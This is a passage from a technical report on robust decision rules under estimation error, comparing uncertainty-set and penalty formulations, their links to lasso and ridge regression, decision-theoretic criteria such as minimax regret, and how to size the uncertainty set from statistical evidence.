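Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, compare the penalty and constraint versions of robust control problems in continuous time. The value of each problem can be obtained from the other by a Legendre transform, a standard way of replacing a constraint with a penalty. They add that some of these equivalent problems are easier to solve and others easier to interpret. In the static Gaussian case, the uncertainty set is perhaps easier to interpret, since κ is a number of standard errors. The penalty version keeps the objective quadratic when c is quadratic, and without further constraints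 it has a closed-form solution.

The two rules also share decisions. Let x* be the best decision for radius κ and let s* be its standard error. If s* is positive, x* is also the best decision for the penalty weight

λ = κ/s*.

The proof uses the inequality (λ/2)s² ≥ κs − κ²/(2λ), which holds because the difference between the two sides is (λs − κ)²/(2λ). Hence the penalised value of any decision is at most its worst-case value over the ellipsoid plus κ²/(2λ), with equality at x*. Since x* has the highest worst-case value, no decision has a higher penalised value than x*. The proof needs no assumption about the cost or the set of allowed decisions.

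| Penalty weight λ | Decision | Radius κ with the same decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.610, 0.577) | 0.50 |
| 2 | (0.439, 0.556) | 0.74 |
| 4.1 | (0.275, 0.515) | 1.00 |
| 29 | (0.051, 0.278) | 2.00 |
| about 250 | (0.006, 0.054) | 3.00 |
| none | (0, 0) | 3.25 or more |

The matching λ depends on the decision, so nobody can compute it before solving the problem. It also grows very fast near the radius at which the robust decision switches to doing nothing.

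Converting λ to an equivalent κ works for convex problems but can fail when the choice is from a list. Suppose the options are to do nothing, to take an option with an estimate of 0.4 and a standard error of 1, or to take one with an estimate of 1.0 and a standard error of 2. With λ = 0.6 the penalised values are 0, 0.1 and −0.2, so the middle option has the highest value. No κ selects it, because it beats doing nothing only if κ is below 0.4 and beats the riskier option only if κ is above 0.6.

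### Where the two rules differ

The rules can produce the same decisions, but the choice between them matters once someone uses the same value of κ or λ for more than one problem.

The penalty deducts more than the set when the stakes are large and less when they are small, because doubling x doubles the set's deduction κs and quadruples the penalty (λ/2)s². With κ = 1 and λ = 4.1, which give the same decision in the example, the set deducts 0.81 and the penalty 1.35 for the plug-in decision (1.0, 0.6). For half the plug-in decision, the deductions are 0.40 and 0.34.

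At the shared decision (0.275, 0.515), the penalty deducts 0.12, exactly half of the 0.24 that the set deducts. The penalised value of 0.29 is therefore not a guaranteed payoff over the ellipse, where the worst payoff is 0.17. Anyone who reports a value with the decision should state whether it is the penalised value or the worst-case payoff.

κ is a pure number, while λ has units of one over the payoff. A decision-maker who restates payoffs in cents instead of dollars must divide λ by 100 to keep the same decision, but can leave κ unchanged. Using a small project's λ for a large one makes the rule much more cautious relative to the size of the project.

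*Doing nothing.* The standard error is proportional to the stake, so the uncertainty set's deduction can cancel the whole gain from acting, even when the stake is small. The penalty is proportional to the square of the stake, so it becomes negligible next to the gain as the stake approaches zero. If the cost is also flat near zero, as in the example, the penalty rule always takes some stake unless all the estimates are zero. With λ = 1,000 it still puts 0.015 into activity two. Such small stakes can be a nuisance if every activity needs some attention to run. The rule can reject an option when the choice is all or nothing. For example, one whole unit of activity two has a penalised value of 0.6 − 0.02λ before other costs, which is negative once λ exceeds 30.

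With four times the data, V falls to a quarter of its size. For a given decision, the penalty also falls to a quarter, but the deduction from the uncertainty set only halves. The next table shows the stake in activity one as the data grow, if the estimates stay at 1.0 and 0.6.

| Amount of data | Standard error of activity one | Stake with κ = 1 | Stake with λ = 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
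| 4 times | 0.40 | 0.611 | 0.603 |
| 16 times | 0.20 | 0.803 | 0.859 |
| 100 times | 0.08 | 0.921 | 0.974 |

Both stakes approach the plug-in value of 1.0 as the sample grows. With κ = 1, the reduction stays close to one standard error and is 0.079 at 100 times the data. With a fixed λ, the reduction at that sample size is 0.026, about a third of a standard error, and the fraction keeps falling. In large samples, a fixed λ therefore gives almost the same stake as the plug-in rule, and the difference is small even relative to the remaining estimation error.

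Hansen and Miao found that the deduction fades in the same way when the exposure shrinks instead of the error. In their example the payoff depends on the unknown parameter only in proportion to ε, the length of a time interval. With a fixed coefficient on entropy, the robustness adjustment is of order ε², so it becomes negligible relative to the payoff as ε shrinks. They saw little reason to hold the coefficient fixed and made it proportional to ε, which makes λ proportional to 1/ε. The deduction then shrinks in proportion to the exposure, as it does with an uncertainty set.

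Whether the fading is a fault depends on what λ stands for. If it describes how much the decision-maker dislikes uncertainty in her total payoff, cutting her exposure to a tenth should cut the penalty to a hundredth. If it stands for distrust of the estimates, it is odd that the distrust nearly disappears when the stakes are small, and a fixed κ seems to describe it better.

### Penalised regression as a robust rule

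Statisticians had been subtracting penalties from regressions long before anyone derived them from an opponent. Let b be a vector of n outcomes and A a matrix with one column for each feature, such as age or income. A regression chooses coefficients β to minimise the squared length of the residual b − Aβ. Dividing by 2n and dropping a term without β turns this into the problem

maximise g'β − ½β'Gβ, where g = A'b/n and G = A'A/n.

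This is the same decision problem as before, with the coefficients as the decision. Noise in the outcomes makes the estimate g inaccurate, but if the features are exact, ½β'Gβ is a known function of β.

Both robust rules give familiar methods. A box around g with half-width κσᵢ for component i deducts κσ₁|β₁| + … + κσ_d|β_d|. This gives the lasso, which Tibshirani proposed in 1996, and it sets many coefficients exactly to zero. The quadratic penalty with V equal to a multiple of the identity matrix deducts a multiple of |β|². This gives ridge regression, which shrinks all the coefficients but rarely removes one. If the outcomes have independent noise of variance σ², V is σ²G/n, and the penalty rule divides every ordinary least-squares coefficient by the same number, 1 + λσ²/n. This is the same as ridge regression only if the features are uncorrelated and have the same scale.

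The research literature mostly took another route, in which the errors lie in the features. El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, minimised the longest residual that could arise when A and b are uncertain within known bounds. The simplest version leaves b exact and lets an error matrix Δ be added to A, where the squares of its entries sum to at most ρ². Then

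1. the new residual is b − Aβ − Δβ, and its length is at most |b − Aβ| + |Δβ|;
2. |Δβ| is at most ρ|β|, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality applied to each row;
3. some Δ reaches both bounds, by pushing every observation further in the direction of its existing residual.

The worst residual therefore has length |b − Aβ| + ρ|β|, an ordinary regression criterion plus a penalty. El Ghaoui and Lebret pointed out that this is useful in practice because a bound on the data errors fixes the strength of the penalty. Their method needs about as much computation as one singular value decomposition, a routine matrix operation.

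Ridge regression squares both terms but has the same solutions at different penalty weights. If β solves the unsquared version, it also solves ridge regression with weight ρ|b − Aβ|/|β| on |β|². As with κ and λ, the conversion depends on the solution, so the usual ridge weight does not directly measure the size of the errors.

*Robust Regression and Lasso* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) uses a different uncertainty set, which limits the error in feature i (column i of A) to length at most cᵢ and places no joint limit on the errors. The error in feature i can lengthen the residual by at most cᵢ|βᵢ|, and in the worst case all the errors add to the residual in the same direction, so the penalty is c₁|β₁| + … + c_d|β_d|. Equal bounds on features of equal length give the lasso. The result now appears in textbooks such as *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026).

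The column-wise bounds also explain why the lasso drops features. In a regression of the outcome b on a single feature a, the best coefficient is zero when |a'b|/|b| ≤ c. The left side is the distance from a to the nearest column perpendicular to b, so the lasso drops the feature exactly when a permitted error could have created its whole apparent relation to the outcome. With several features, Xu and colleagues show that, roughly, a coefficient is non-zero if its feature remains relevant under all permitted errors. For a similar reason, the ellipsoidal rule stops acting when zero lies within the set.

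Other uncertainty sets lead to other penalties. Xu and colleagues showed that any norm of β can serve as the penalty, given a suitable joint limit on the column errors. The elastic net, a popular method that adds a lasso penalty to a ridge-type one, corresponds to an error matrix with two parts, one bounded column by column and the other bounded as a whole.

A simple uncertainty set can also produce a squared penalty if the uncertain number multiplies a square. *Weighted Elastic Net Penalized Mean-Variance Portfolio Design and Computation* (Ho, Sun and Xin, 2015) considers an investor who minimises a portfolio's variance minus its expected return. Intervals around the estimated mean returns add a penalty on the absolute holdings. Intervals around the variances, when the covariances are known, add a penalty on the squared holdings, because each asset's worst variance is the largest one allowed.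 A squared penalty alone is therefore not enough to tell whether an investor is worried about means or variances.

### Limits of the equivalence

Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, showed when a worst-case regression equals a penalised one. The two are always equal if the measures of the error matrix and the residual match, meaning that for each β the set lets Δβ be any vector whose size, in the residual's measure, is at most a multiple of the penalty on β. Δβ can then point exactly along the residual, as in step 3 above.

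Least squares with a separate limit ρ on every entry of A does not satisfy this condition. For observation j with residual rⱼ, the worst error adds t = ρ(|β₁| + … + |β_d|) to the size of the residual. The worst length is the square root of the sum of (|rⱼ| + t)² over all n observations. Its excess over the original length depends on the pattern of the residuals. With 100 observations, the excess is 10t if all the residuals have the same size, but close to t if one very large residual accounts for nearly all the length. No fixed penalty on β can match both cases. The excess always lies between t and √n·t, a range that widens as n grows.

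The gap can change the solution as well as the optimal value. Bertsimas and Copenhaver constructed cases in which the robust solution differs from the penalised solution for every positive penalty weight, so tuning the weight cannot recover the robust solution. The worst-case problem is still convex, so a user who cares about entry-by-entry errors can solve it directly. The equivalence does hold for entry-by-entry limits if the regression minimises the sum of absolute residuals or the largest absolute residual.

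Different uncertainty sets can lead to the same penalty. For least squares, a whole family of sets gives exactly the penalty ρ|β|. These sets all measure Δ, the error in the feature matrix A, by its singular values, but in different ways. The penalty protects against the errors in all of them, so an analyst cannot infer from it which errors are likely. In many regressions, the features are accurate and only the outcomes are noisy, so uncertainty about g is a better reason for the penalty than a bound on errors in A.

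## Worst case, regret or average: the criteria behind the rules

Under both the set rule and the penalty, a decision-maker plans as if an opponent picks bad parameters. Whether she should do so is a question for decision theory, which has several criteria for ranking decisions when θ is unknown. These criteria can give different rankings even in a very small problem, where she can adopt a new option worth θ or keep a status quo worth 0, and has an estimate θ̂ with Gaussian error and standard error s.

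### Six ways to rank decisions

Abraham Wald's maximin criterion ranks plans by their lowest expected payoff over all values of θ. A plan specifies what to do for every possible estimate, and the expectation is over repeated samples. With Gaussian errors, any plan that adopts for some estimates will sometimes adopt when θ is negative, so its expected payoff is below zero for some θ. Never adopting earns zero for every θ, so maximin always keeps the status quo, even if θ̂ is fifty standard errors above zero.

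Leonard Savage proposed the minimax regret criterion in 1951, which ranks a plan by its largest expected regret. Stoye (2007), in *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Finite Samples and Missing Outcome Data*, explains that minimax regret concentrates on the values of θ where the choice matters a lot, while maximin concentrates on those where outcomes are bad, even if no choice could improve them. In the adopt-or-keep problem, the minimax regret rule is to adopt whenever θ̂ is above zero.

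*Bayesian expected payoff.* With a prior N(m, τ²), the posterior mean of θ is (τ²θ̂ + s²m)/(τ² + s²), which is positive when θ̂ exceeds −ms²/τ².

*Maxmin over a set of priors.* In Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), the decision-maker has a set of priors and ranks each decision by its lowest expected payoff under any of them. If each prior puts all its weight on one θ in the uncertainty set, this criterion gives the set rule, which is to adopt when θ̂ exceeds κs.

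*Variational preferences.* Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006) let the opponent choose any distribution P, subject to a penalty c(P). If c is zero inside a set and infinite outside it, the result is the set rule. If c is proportional to relative entropy, the result is the quadratic penalty.

The *smooth ambiguity* criterion of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005) applies a concave function φ to the expected payoff for each θ, then averages the results over a distribution for θ. No opponent chooses θ. If the distribution is N(θ̂, s²) and φ(v) = −exp(−λv), the ranking of decisions is the same as under the penalty.

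In *Robust Decision Theory and Econometrics*, Chamberlain (2020) applies the last three to an investor who doubts the return distribution she has assumed, and notes that most work advising investors still uses Bayesian expected utility.

| Criterion | Adopts when |
|---|---|
| Maximin over all θ | never |
| Minimax regret | θ̂ > 0 |
| Bayesian, prior N(m, τ²) | θ̂ > −ms²/τ² |
| Set rule | θ̂ > κs |
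| Penalty, or smooth ambiguity with exponential φ | θ̂ > λs²/2 |

In the running example, activity one has θ̂ = 1.0 and s = 0.8. Minimax regret adopts it, a set rule with κ = 1.5 rejects it, and a penalty rule rejects it once λ exceeds 3.1.

### What each criterion gives up

Savage's 1954 axioms imply that a decision-maker has one prior and maximises expected payoff. Each of the other criteria drops or weakens an axiom of this kind.

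Maximin and its relatives drop *independence*, the condition that mixing two options with the same third option never changes their ranking. Independence implies that a mixture of two equally good options is no better than either. Suppose a bag holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. One ticket pays 1 if a drawn ball is red, and another pays 1 if it is black. In the worst case, either ticket could be worthless, but half a share in each pays ½ for certain. Maximin therefore ranks the mixture strictly above either ticket, for the same reason that the ellipsoid leads to spreading a stake over activities with independent errors.

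Gilboa and Schmeidler keep independence only for mixtures with a sure amount. The set rule satisfies this weaker condition because shrinking two options in the same proportion also shrinks their worst values in that proportion. The penalty violates it. With λ = 2, one unit of activity one has a penalised value of 0.36 and one unit of activity two has 0.56, so activity two ranks higher. For a tenth of a unit of each, the values are 0.094 and 0.060, so activity one ranks higher. Variational preferences allow such reversals because they weaken the condition further, requiring two options mixed with a sure amount to keep their ranking when the sure amount changes but not when the proportions do.

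Smooth ambiguity allows the same reversals and also treats uncertainty about θ differently from uncertainty about the outcome given θ. A Bayesian multiplies the probability of θ by the probability of an outcome given θ and cares only about the product. Under smooth ambiguity, two gambles with the same overall odds can differ in value if more of the uncertainty in one comes from θ.

Minimax regret satisfies independence but violates the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which requires the ranking of two options to stay the same when a third becomes available. Suppose adopting a new option pays θ, which is either 4 or −3, and keeping the status quo pays 0. The largest regret is 3 from adopting and 4 from keeping, so the decision-maker adopts. Now add a bet that pays −10 if θ is 4 and 4 if θ is −3. The largest regret from adopting rises to 7, because when θ is −3 the bet earns 4 and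 adopting loses 3. Keeping still has a largest regret of 4, and the bet has one of 14. She then keeps the status quo because of an option she would never take. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats such violations as the behavioural sign that someone perceives ambiguity.

Which of these losses is worst is partly a matter of taste. Dependence on the menu of options seems awkward for an organisation that has to justify its choices, because anyone who can add an option can steer the result.

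### The game against Nature

Wald treated the choice of a plan as a game in which Nature picks θ to do the most harm. If Nature may randomise, its best strategy is a probability distribution for θ, called the least favourable prior. The decision-maker's best plan is the Bayesian response to that prior, so the minimax regret result is easy to check.

1. Suppose θ is 0.75s or −0.75s with equal probability. The best response is to adopt when θ̂ is positive, since the positive value is then the likelier one.
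2. This plan errs 23% of the time, so its average regret is 0.75s × 0.23 = 0.17s. No plan has a lower average against this prior, and a plan's largest regret is at least its average. No plan can therefore have a largest regret below 0.17s.
3. The regret of "adopt when θ̂ > 0" at any θ is |θ| times the probability that the error outweighs θ. This product is largest at |θ| = 0.75s, where it is 0.17s. The plan reaches the bound, so it is minimax.

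According to Opocher's *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), Hirano and Porter (2009) proved the large-sample version, that no other rule has a lower worst-case regret when the estimate is efficient and the two options are nearly equal.

This is a respectable defence of the plug-in rule, but only for one option judged alone with nothing known about θ in advance. A Bayesian who knew or could estimate that most of the 100 yes-or-no projects were bad would demand stronger evidence before accepting one, whereas minimax regret applied project by project cannot use that knowledge.

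Stoye (2009), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples*, derived exact rules for choosing between two treatments at any sample size. Picking the treatment with the better average is often close to optimal, but for small samples and some designs the best rule is quite different. When outcomes are success or failure and patients are assigned by coin toss, the exact rule is to adopt the new treatment if its successes plus the old treatment's failures exceed the old treatment's successes plus the new one's failures. When the two groups are the same size, this is equivalent to picking the treatment with the better average.

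The rule can make odd choices when the groups differ in size. Suppose all 20 patients on the new treatment recover, and 31 of 40 on the old one. Adding each treatment's successes to the other's failures gives 29 for the new treatment and 31 for the old, so the rule keeps the old. This happens because the rule is based on the least favourable prior, under which one treatment succeeds with some probability a and the other with probability 1 − a. A failure of the old treatment is then exactly as strong evidence for the new one as a success of the new one. These data make such a prior hard to believe, but the rule is optimal before the data arrive and does not revise the worst case afterwards.

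In an experiment on providing information, *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) found 18 subgroups where the minimax regret rule withheld the treatment although a one-sided test approved it, two at the 5% level and 16 at the 10% level. Many of these cases had unequal groups. In most disagreements, however, the test was more conservative than the regret rule.

A minimax-regret rule can also make no use of the data. If a treatment's effect may vary without limit with a continuous trait such as income, the sample is uninformative about the next person, because nobody in it has exactly the same income. As Opocher explains, when both treatments' outcomes are unknown, the exact rule then assigns everyone a treatment by coin toss. Limiting how much the effect can vary with income makes the data useful again.

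### The prior behind a threshold

A simple way to judge a rule is to ask which prior would lead a Bayesian to the same threshold. For the set rule, setting −ms²/τ² equal to κs gives

m = −κτ²/s.

With τ = 1 and κ = 1, the implied prior mean is −1.25 when s is 0.8, −2.5 when s is 0.4 and −5 when s is 0.2. More precise data therefore require a more pessimistic prior. A prior opinion of an option should not depend on the size of a sample collected later, so no single Gaussian prior reproduces the set rule.

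The same calculation for the penalty gives λs²/2 = −ms²/τ², or m = −λτ²/2, which does not depend on s. In this problem, a decision-maker with a fixed λ acts like a Bayesian with a somewhat pessimistic prior. This also shows why the penalty fades as data accumulate.

Changing the shape of the prior does not make a Bayesian follow the set rule, as long as the prior's variance is finite. When s is very large, the posterior is close to the prior, so the Bayesian's threshold can be κs only if the prior mean is zero. But then a positive estimate pulls the posterior mean above zero, and the Bayesian adopts at some values of θ̂ below κs.

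The one exception is a prior that is flat on each side of zero but higher on the negative side, so that a loss of any size is a fixed number of times as plausible as a gain of the same size. This prior has no natural scale, so its threshold is a fixed number of standard errors for every s. The ratio has to be 13 to 1 for κ = 1 and 80 to 1 for κ = 1.645. A flat symmetric prior gives the same thresholds if the loss from a wrong adoption is weighted 13 or 80 times as heavily as an equally large missed gain.

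### How much worse is a wrong adoption?

A one-sided hypothesis test at the 5% level adopts the new option when θ̂ exceeds 1.645 standard errors, which is the set rule with κ = 1.645. Tetenov (2012), in *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*, asked which preferences would justify such a test. He separated the regret from adopting an inferior option from the regret from rejecting a superior one, multiplied the first by a weight K, and chose the threshold that minimises the larger of the two maximum regrets. At that threshold, the two maxima are equal after weighting.

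For a threshold of κs, the largest regret from wrong adoption is s times the maximum over h > 0 of hΦ(−h − κ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For wrong rejection it is s times the maximum of hΦ(κ − h). The weight that justifies the threshold is the ratio of the two:

| Threshold κ | Test level | Worst regret, wrong adoption | Worst regret, wrong rejection | Weight K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
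| 0 | 50% | 0.170s | 0.170s | 1 |
| 0.41 | 34% | 0.094s | 0.281s | 3 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.033s | 0.506s | 15 |
| 1.645 | 5% | 0.008s | 0.837s | 102 |
| 2.33 | 1% | 0.0013s | 1.264s | 970 |

A 5% test therefore makes sense under this criterion only if losing a dollar by adopting is about 102 times as bad as missing a dollar by rejecting. Even κ = 1 requires a weight of 15. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, cannot explain weights this large. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, uses a factor of 3 as an example, which leads to a 34% test.

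A more familiar calculation gives a weight of 19 to 1 for a 5% test. It assigns a fixed loss to each type of mistake, however small the harm, so wrong adoptions with θ just below zero count in full. If the loss is instead proportional to the size of θ, those mistakes add almost nothing. The expected loss from wrong adoption is then largest at about θ = −0.4s, where the test adopts only 2% of the time, so the weight has to be much larger for that loss to matter.

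Manski and Tetenov (2016) compared the two rules for a trial with 145 patients per group and a yes-or-no outcome, a comparison also described in *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019). Choosing the treatment with the better success rate had a maximum regret of 0.01, compared with 0.05 for a 5% test. The test did worst when the new treatment raised the success rate by about eight percentage points, an improvement it missed roughly 60% of the time. The Gaussian formulas give the same two maximum regrets, since s is at most about 0.059 in such a trial.

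Tetenov's 2014 paper offers a different justification for tests, in which the regulator's opponent is a company and not Nature. The company knows whether its product works and profits from approval either way. If a trial costs $10 million and approval is worth $200 million, a company with a worthless product will run the trial whenever its chance of approval exceeds 5%. A test at the 5% level or below deters it, and even a maximin regulator can then approve products, because bad ones no longer apply. This is a good argument for drug approval. It does not help an investor or a shop choosing κ, whose estimates have no motive to mislead. (The optimizer's curse does select estimates that are too high, but raising κ does not discourage them from applying.)

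Both calculations assume that the choice is final. *When is statistical evidence strong enough* (2026) adds the option of paying for a second round of data. With a weight K on wrong adoption, the best plan in the first round is to reject below a lower threshold, adopt above an upper one, and collect more data in between.

### Sims's objection and the replies

In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001), Christopher Sims made two criticisms of the use of worst-case methods in monetary policy.

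His objection on grounds of rationality is that people who apply maxmin separately to each choice can accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Suppose someone thinks the probability of an event lies between 0.4 and 0.6. She owes 1 if it happens, so the debt's worst expected cost is 0.60, and she pays 0.59 to be rid of it. Later she owes 1 if the event does not happen, and again pays 0.59. She has paid 1.18 to escape two debts that together would have cost exactly 1.

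She would have refused if she had considered both debts together, because they cancel. So one reply is that a robust decision-maker should choose a whole plan in advance. This works when she can foresee her later choices, which is difficult. Nehring (2016) discusses ambiguity aversion as a rational taste but still calls its difficulties with choices over time "disconcerting".

The complaint about substance seems to me harder to answer, and it does not depend on any axiom. Sims pointed out that the robust models of his day allowed for errors in the coefficients of a linear approximation but left out larger unknowns, such as whether inflation affects output in the long run or whether a central bank could lose control of falling prices. He feared that talk of robustness would lead people to neglect the doubts that are hard to model. An ellipsoid built from V has the same limitation because it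 covers only sampling error. In the dose example, V was zero, so the ellipsoid would have contained a single point.

Hansen and Sargent (2001) argue for the worst-case method in *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory*. Experiments by Daniel Ellsberg and others had shown that people do not always behave as if they had a single prior, and a policymaker may not have one. The hypothetical opponent in their method can change how shocks depend on the past, which allows for broader errors than a mistake in one coefficient. They limit the opponent to models that are hard to tell apart statistically. In a small model of monetary policy, their two robust rules did worse than the ordinary rule when the model was right and better when it was wrong by enough.

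Sims still thought minimax calculations were useful for generating priors that a decision-maker could inspect, and discard if they made no sense. The implied priors above are easy to inspect. Someone who uses κ = 1.645 should be willing to say that losses are 80 times as plausible as gains, or that losses matter 80 times as much, or give another reason for the caution.

### Regret over an ellipsoid

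Another criterion combines regret with uncertainty sets by minimising the largest regret over the θ in a set around the estimate. Hauser, Krishnamurthy and Tütüncü (2013) propose this in *Relative Robust Portfolio Optimization* for fund managers, whose pay often depends on how they do against competitors. Holding cash gives a manager an excellent worst case, but she may lose clients if the market rises.

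In the running example, the regret of any decision x works out as half the squared distance between θ and x. The rule should therefore choose the x whose farthest point in the ellipse is as near as possible, which is the centre. So minimax regret over the ellipse gives the plug-in decision (1.0, 0.6), for every κ. With κ = 1:

| Decision | Worst payoff over the ellipse | Largest regret over the ellipse |
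|---|---|---|
| Plug-in (1.0, 0.6) | −0.13 | 0.32 |
| Set rule (0.275, 0.515) | 0.17 | 1.17 |

The set rule's regret is largest when activity one is really worth about 1.8 and the decision-maker has put only 0.275 into it. For quadratic costs in general, if only equality constraints restrict the decision, minimising the largest regret over any set symmetric around θ̂ gives the plug-in rule.

With inequality constraints, the decision that minimises worst-case regret can differ from the plug-in decision. Suppose the decision-maker may adopt the new option for any fraction of the population between 0 and 1, with θ̂ = 0.4, s = 1 and κ = 1, so that θ lies between −0.6 and 1.4. The worst-case regret is 0.6 under full adoption and 1.4 under no adoption. Adopting for 70% of the population gives a regret of 0.42 at either end of this range, which is the lowest possible worst case, while the plug-in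 rule adopts for everyone.

These problems are harder to compute than the set rule. Finding the regret for one θ requires solving an optimisation, so the whole problem has three levels: choose x, let the opponent choose θ, and then find the best decision for that θ. Hauser and colleagues show that the problem is easy when the set is a polytope, a shape with finitely many corners. The best attainable payoff is a convex function of θ, so the largest regret occurs at a corner. It is then enough to solve the ordinary problem for each corner, followed by one more problem with a constraint per corner. A box in d dimensions has 2ᵈ corners, so this method works for a list of scenarios but not for a box around a hundred estimates.

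For an ellipsoid, which has no corners, keeping regret below a level γ means keeping a quadratic function of θ and the rival decision non-negative over all permitted pairs. Checking conditions of this type is computationally intractable in general, so Hauser and colleagues replace it with a stricter condition that standard software can handle. This gives a decision with a valid upper bound on its regret, but another decision may do better. Sampling points from the ellipsoid gives a lower bound on the best achievable regret, and the gap between the two bounds is the most that another decision could improve on theirs.

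Their approximation is exact when the decision faces at most one inequality constraint. With no such constraints, the answer is the plug-in rule, so no new method is needed. A portfolio of 50 shares without short sales has 50 such constraints, so the method gives a bound but no proof of optimality in the cases where an investor would most want to use it.

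## Setting the size of the set from statistical evidence

Apart from Tetenov's loss weights, this report has not yet covered how large κ should be. Many users choose κ to give 95% confidence, but the 95% can refer to the payoff of one decision, to the payoffs of all possible decisions at once, or to the next outcome. With ten parameters, the radius is 1.645 for one decision and 4.28 for all decisions at once.

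### One decision or every decision

For a decision x fixed in advance, with Gaussian estimation errors and standard error s = √(x'Vx), the true payoff θ'x is at least θ̂'x − 1.645s in 95% of samples. The radius 1.645 is enough for any number of parameters. Without the Gaussian assumption, the radius has to be larger. When the analyst knows only the mean and covariance of the errors, Bertsimas and colleagues bound the chance that the true payoff falls below θ̂'x − κs by 1/(1 + κ²), so 95% requires κ = 4.36.

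A common alternative is to choose a set that contains θ in 95% of samples. The quantity (θ̂ − θ)'V⁻¹(θ̂ − θ) is the sum of the squares of d independent standard normal variables, so it has a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom. The radius is the square root of that distribution's 95% quantile, so it is 2.45 for d = 2, 4.28 for d = 10 and 11.15 for d = 100. The sum has mean d, so the radius grows roughly like √d.

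In the running example, κ = 1.645 gives the decision (0.09, 0.36) and a worst-case payoff of 0.07, while κ = 2.45 gives (0.03, 0.18) and 0.016. Changing the rule for setting κ more than halves the total stake, even with only two parameters.

Gorissen and colleagues call the chi-square radius a mistake when the aim is to satisfy one constraint with 95% probability. Their simplest argument is that a set containing only the estimate has no chance of containing θ, yet the constraint still holds half the time. With ten parameters, a set that contains θ in half of all samples has a radius of 3.06, and the bound for a fixed decision then fails only 0.1% of the time. (Their guide gives a far smaller failure rate because it leaves out a square root.) This criticism is right for a decision fixed in advance, but robust decisions come from the same data as the estimate.

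### Scheffé's argument

Let t(x) = (θ̂ − θ)'x/√(x'Vx) be the standardised error of decision x. The question is how large t(x) can get over all x.

1. Write w = V^½x and z = V^−½(θ̂ − θ). The components of z are independent standard normal variables, and t(x) = z'w/|w|.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, t(x) is at most |z|. It reaches |z| when w points along z, which means that x is proportional to V⁻¹(θ̂ − θ).
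3. The largest standardised error is therefore √((θ̂ − θ)'V⁻¹(θ̂ − θ)). The bound θ'x ≥ θ̂'x − κs holds for all decisions at once exactly when this number is at most κ, and that is the condition for θ to lie in the ellipsoid.

The argument is named after the statistician Henry Scheffé. *Conformal Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (Johnstone and Cox, 2021) credits the chi-square region to his 1959 book. The larger radius keeps the bound valid for a decision chosen after seeing the data, however the decision is made.

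A larger set is sometimes worth the extra caution. Suppose ten activities are all worthless, with the quadratic cost of the running example. The robust decision is nonzero whenever θ̂'V⁻¹θ̂ exceeds κ², which happens in 98.8% of samples with κ = 1.645 and in 5% with κ = 4.28. In each of these samples, the computed worst-case payoff is positive even though the decision loses money.

Gupta (2015), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proves a converse to Scheffé's result. If a closed, convex set of any shape, in 95% of samples, protects every linear constraint it is used for, whatever the true θ, it must contain θ in 95% of samples.

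The bound is still loose for most decisions an optimiser makes. The worst x is proportional to V⁻¹(θ̂ − θ), which nobody can compute without knowing θ. An optimiser looks for a high estimated payoff, which depends on both the error and θ. Consider the plug-in decision with ten equally precise estimates and the quadratic cost. If θ is zero, the decision points exactly along the error and the radius must be the full 4.28. If θ is ten standard errors long, the estimated payoff is too high by about 0.9 standard errors on average, and a radius of roughly 2.5 would be enough. If θ is 100 standard errors long, the average excess is only 0.09, so a radius of 1.645 is nearly right.

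Limits on the allowed decisions also reduce the radius. When the choice is one option from a list and the errors are independent, all d errors stay below κ with probability Φ(κ)ᵈ, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Solving for 95% gives much smaller values than the chi-square recipe:

| 95% guarantee for | d = 2 | d = 10 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision fixed in advance | 1.645 | 1.645 | 1.645 |
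| Every option on a list of d | 1.95 | 2.57 | 3.28 |
| Every possible decision | 2.45 | 4.28 | 11.15 |

If the two stakes in the running example can never be negative, only overestimates can do harm, and κ falls from 2.45 to 2.06. An analyst who chooses x from one sample and computes the bound from a second, independent sample needs only κ = 1.645.

### Radii from a posterior

For a Bayesian, a radius of 1.645 is enough even when the decision x is chosen from the data, because x and θ̂ are both fixed once the data are known. With a flat prior, θ'x exceeds θ̂'x − 1.645s with a posterior probability of 95%. When d = 10, the ellipsoid with this radius contains θ with a posterior probability of only 1.25%. This does not weaken the 95% guarantee, because for most of the posterior probability outside the ellipsoid, the payoff of x is still above the bound.

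With the ten worthless activities, the same radius failed in 98.8% of samples, because ten payoffs all close to zero are extremely unlikely under a flat prior. If the prior matches the spread of the true payoffs, the bound fails in 5% of problems on average. The ellipsoid must then use the posterior mean and covariance in place of θ̂ and V, so the estimates shrink even though κ stays small.

Gupta asked how small an uncertainty set can be if every decision that satisfies its constraint throughout the set must also satisfy it with 95% posterior probability. In large samples, the smallest convex set that meets this requirement is the ellipsoid with radius 1.645. A credible region, which contains θ with 95% posterior probability, is larger in at least one direction by a factor of about √χ²/1.645, where χ² is the 95% chi-square quantile with d degrees of freedom and d is the dimension of θ. This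 factor is 2.60 for d = 10, 3.41 for d = 20 and 6.8 for d = 100.

In small samples the posterior may not be Gaussian, and a smallest set need not exist. Gupta therefore proposes slightly larger sets whose guarantee holds at any sample size. One of these sets uses only the posterior mean and covariance and has the radius of 4.36 given above. This is 2.65 times the large-sample ideal for any d, so the set is smaller than a credible region only when there are more than ten parameters. For outcomes that fall into a fixed list of categories, a set built from relative entropy is only 1.49 times the ideal.

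These savings require constraints that are linear in θ, or at least concave. Gupta gives a convex quadratic constraint that needs a set as large as a credible region. The decision-maker must also choose x using only the data behind the posterior. The guarantee can fail if she uses other data, even just to break a tie between two equally good decisions.

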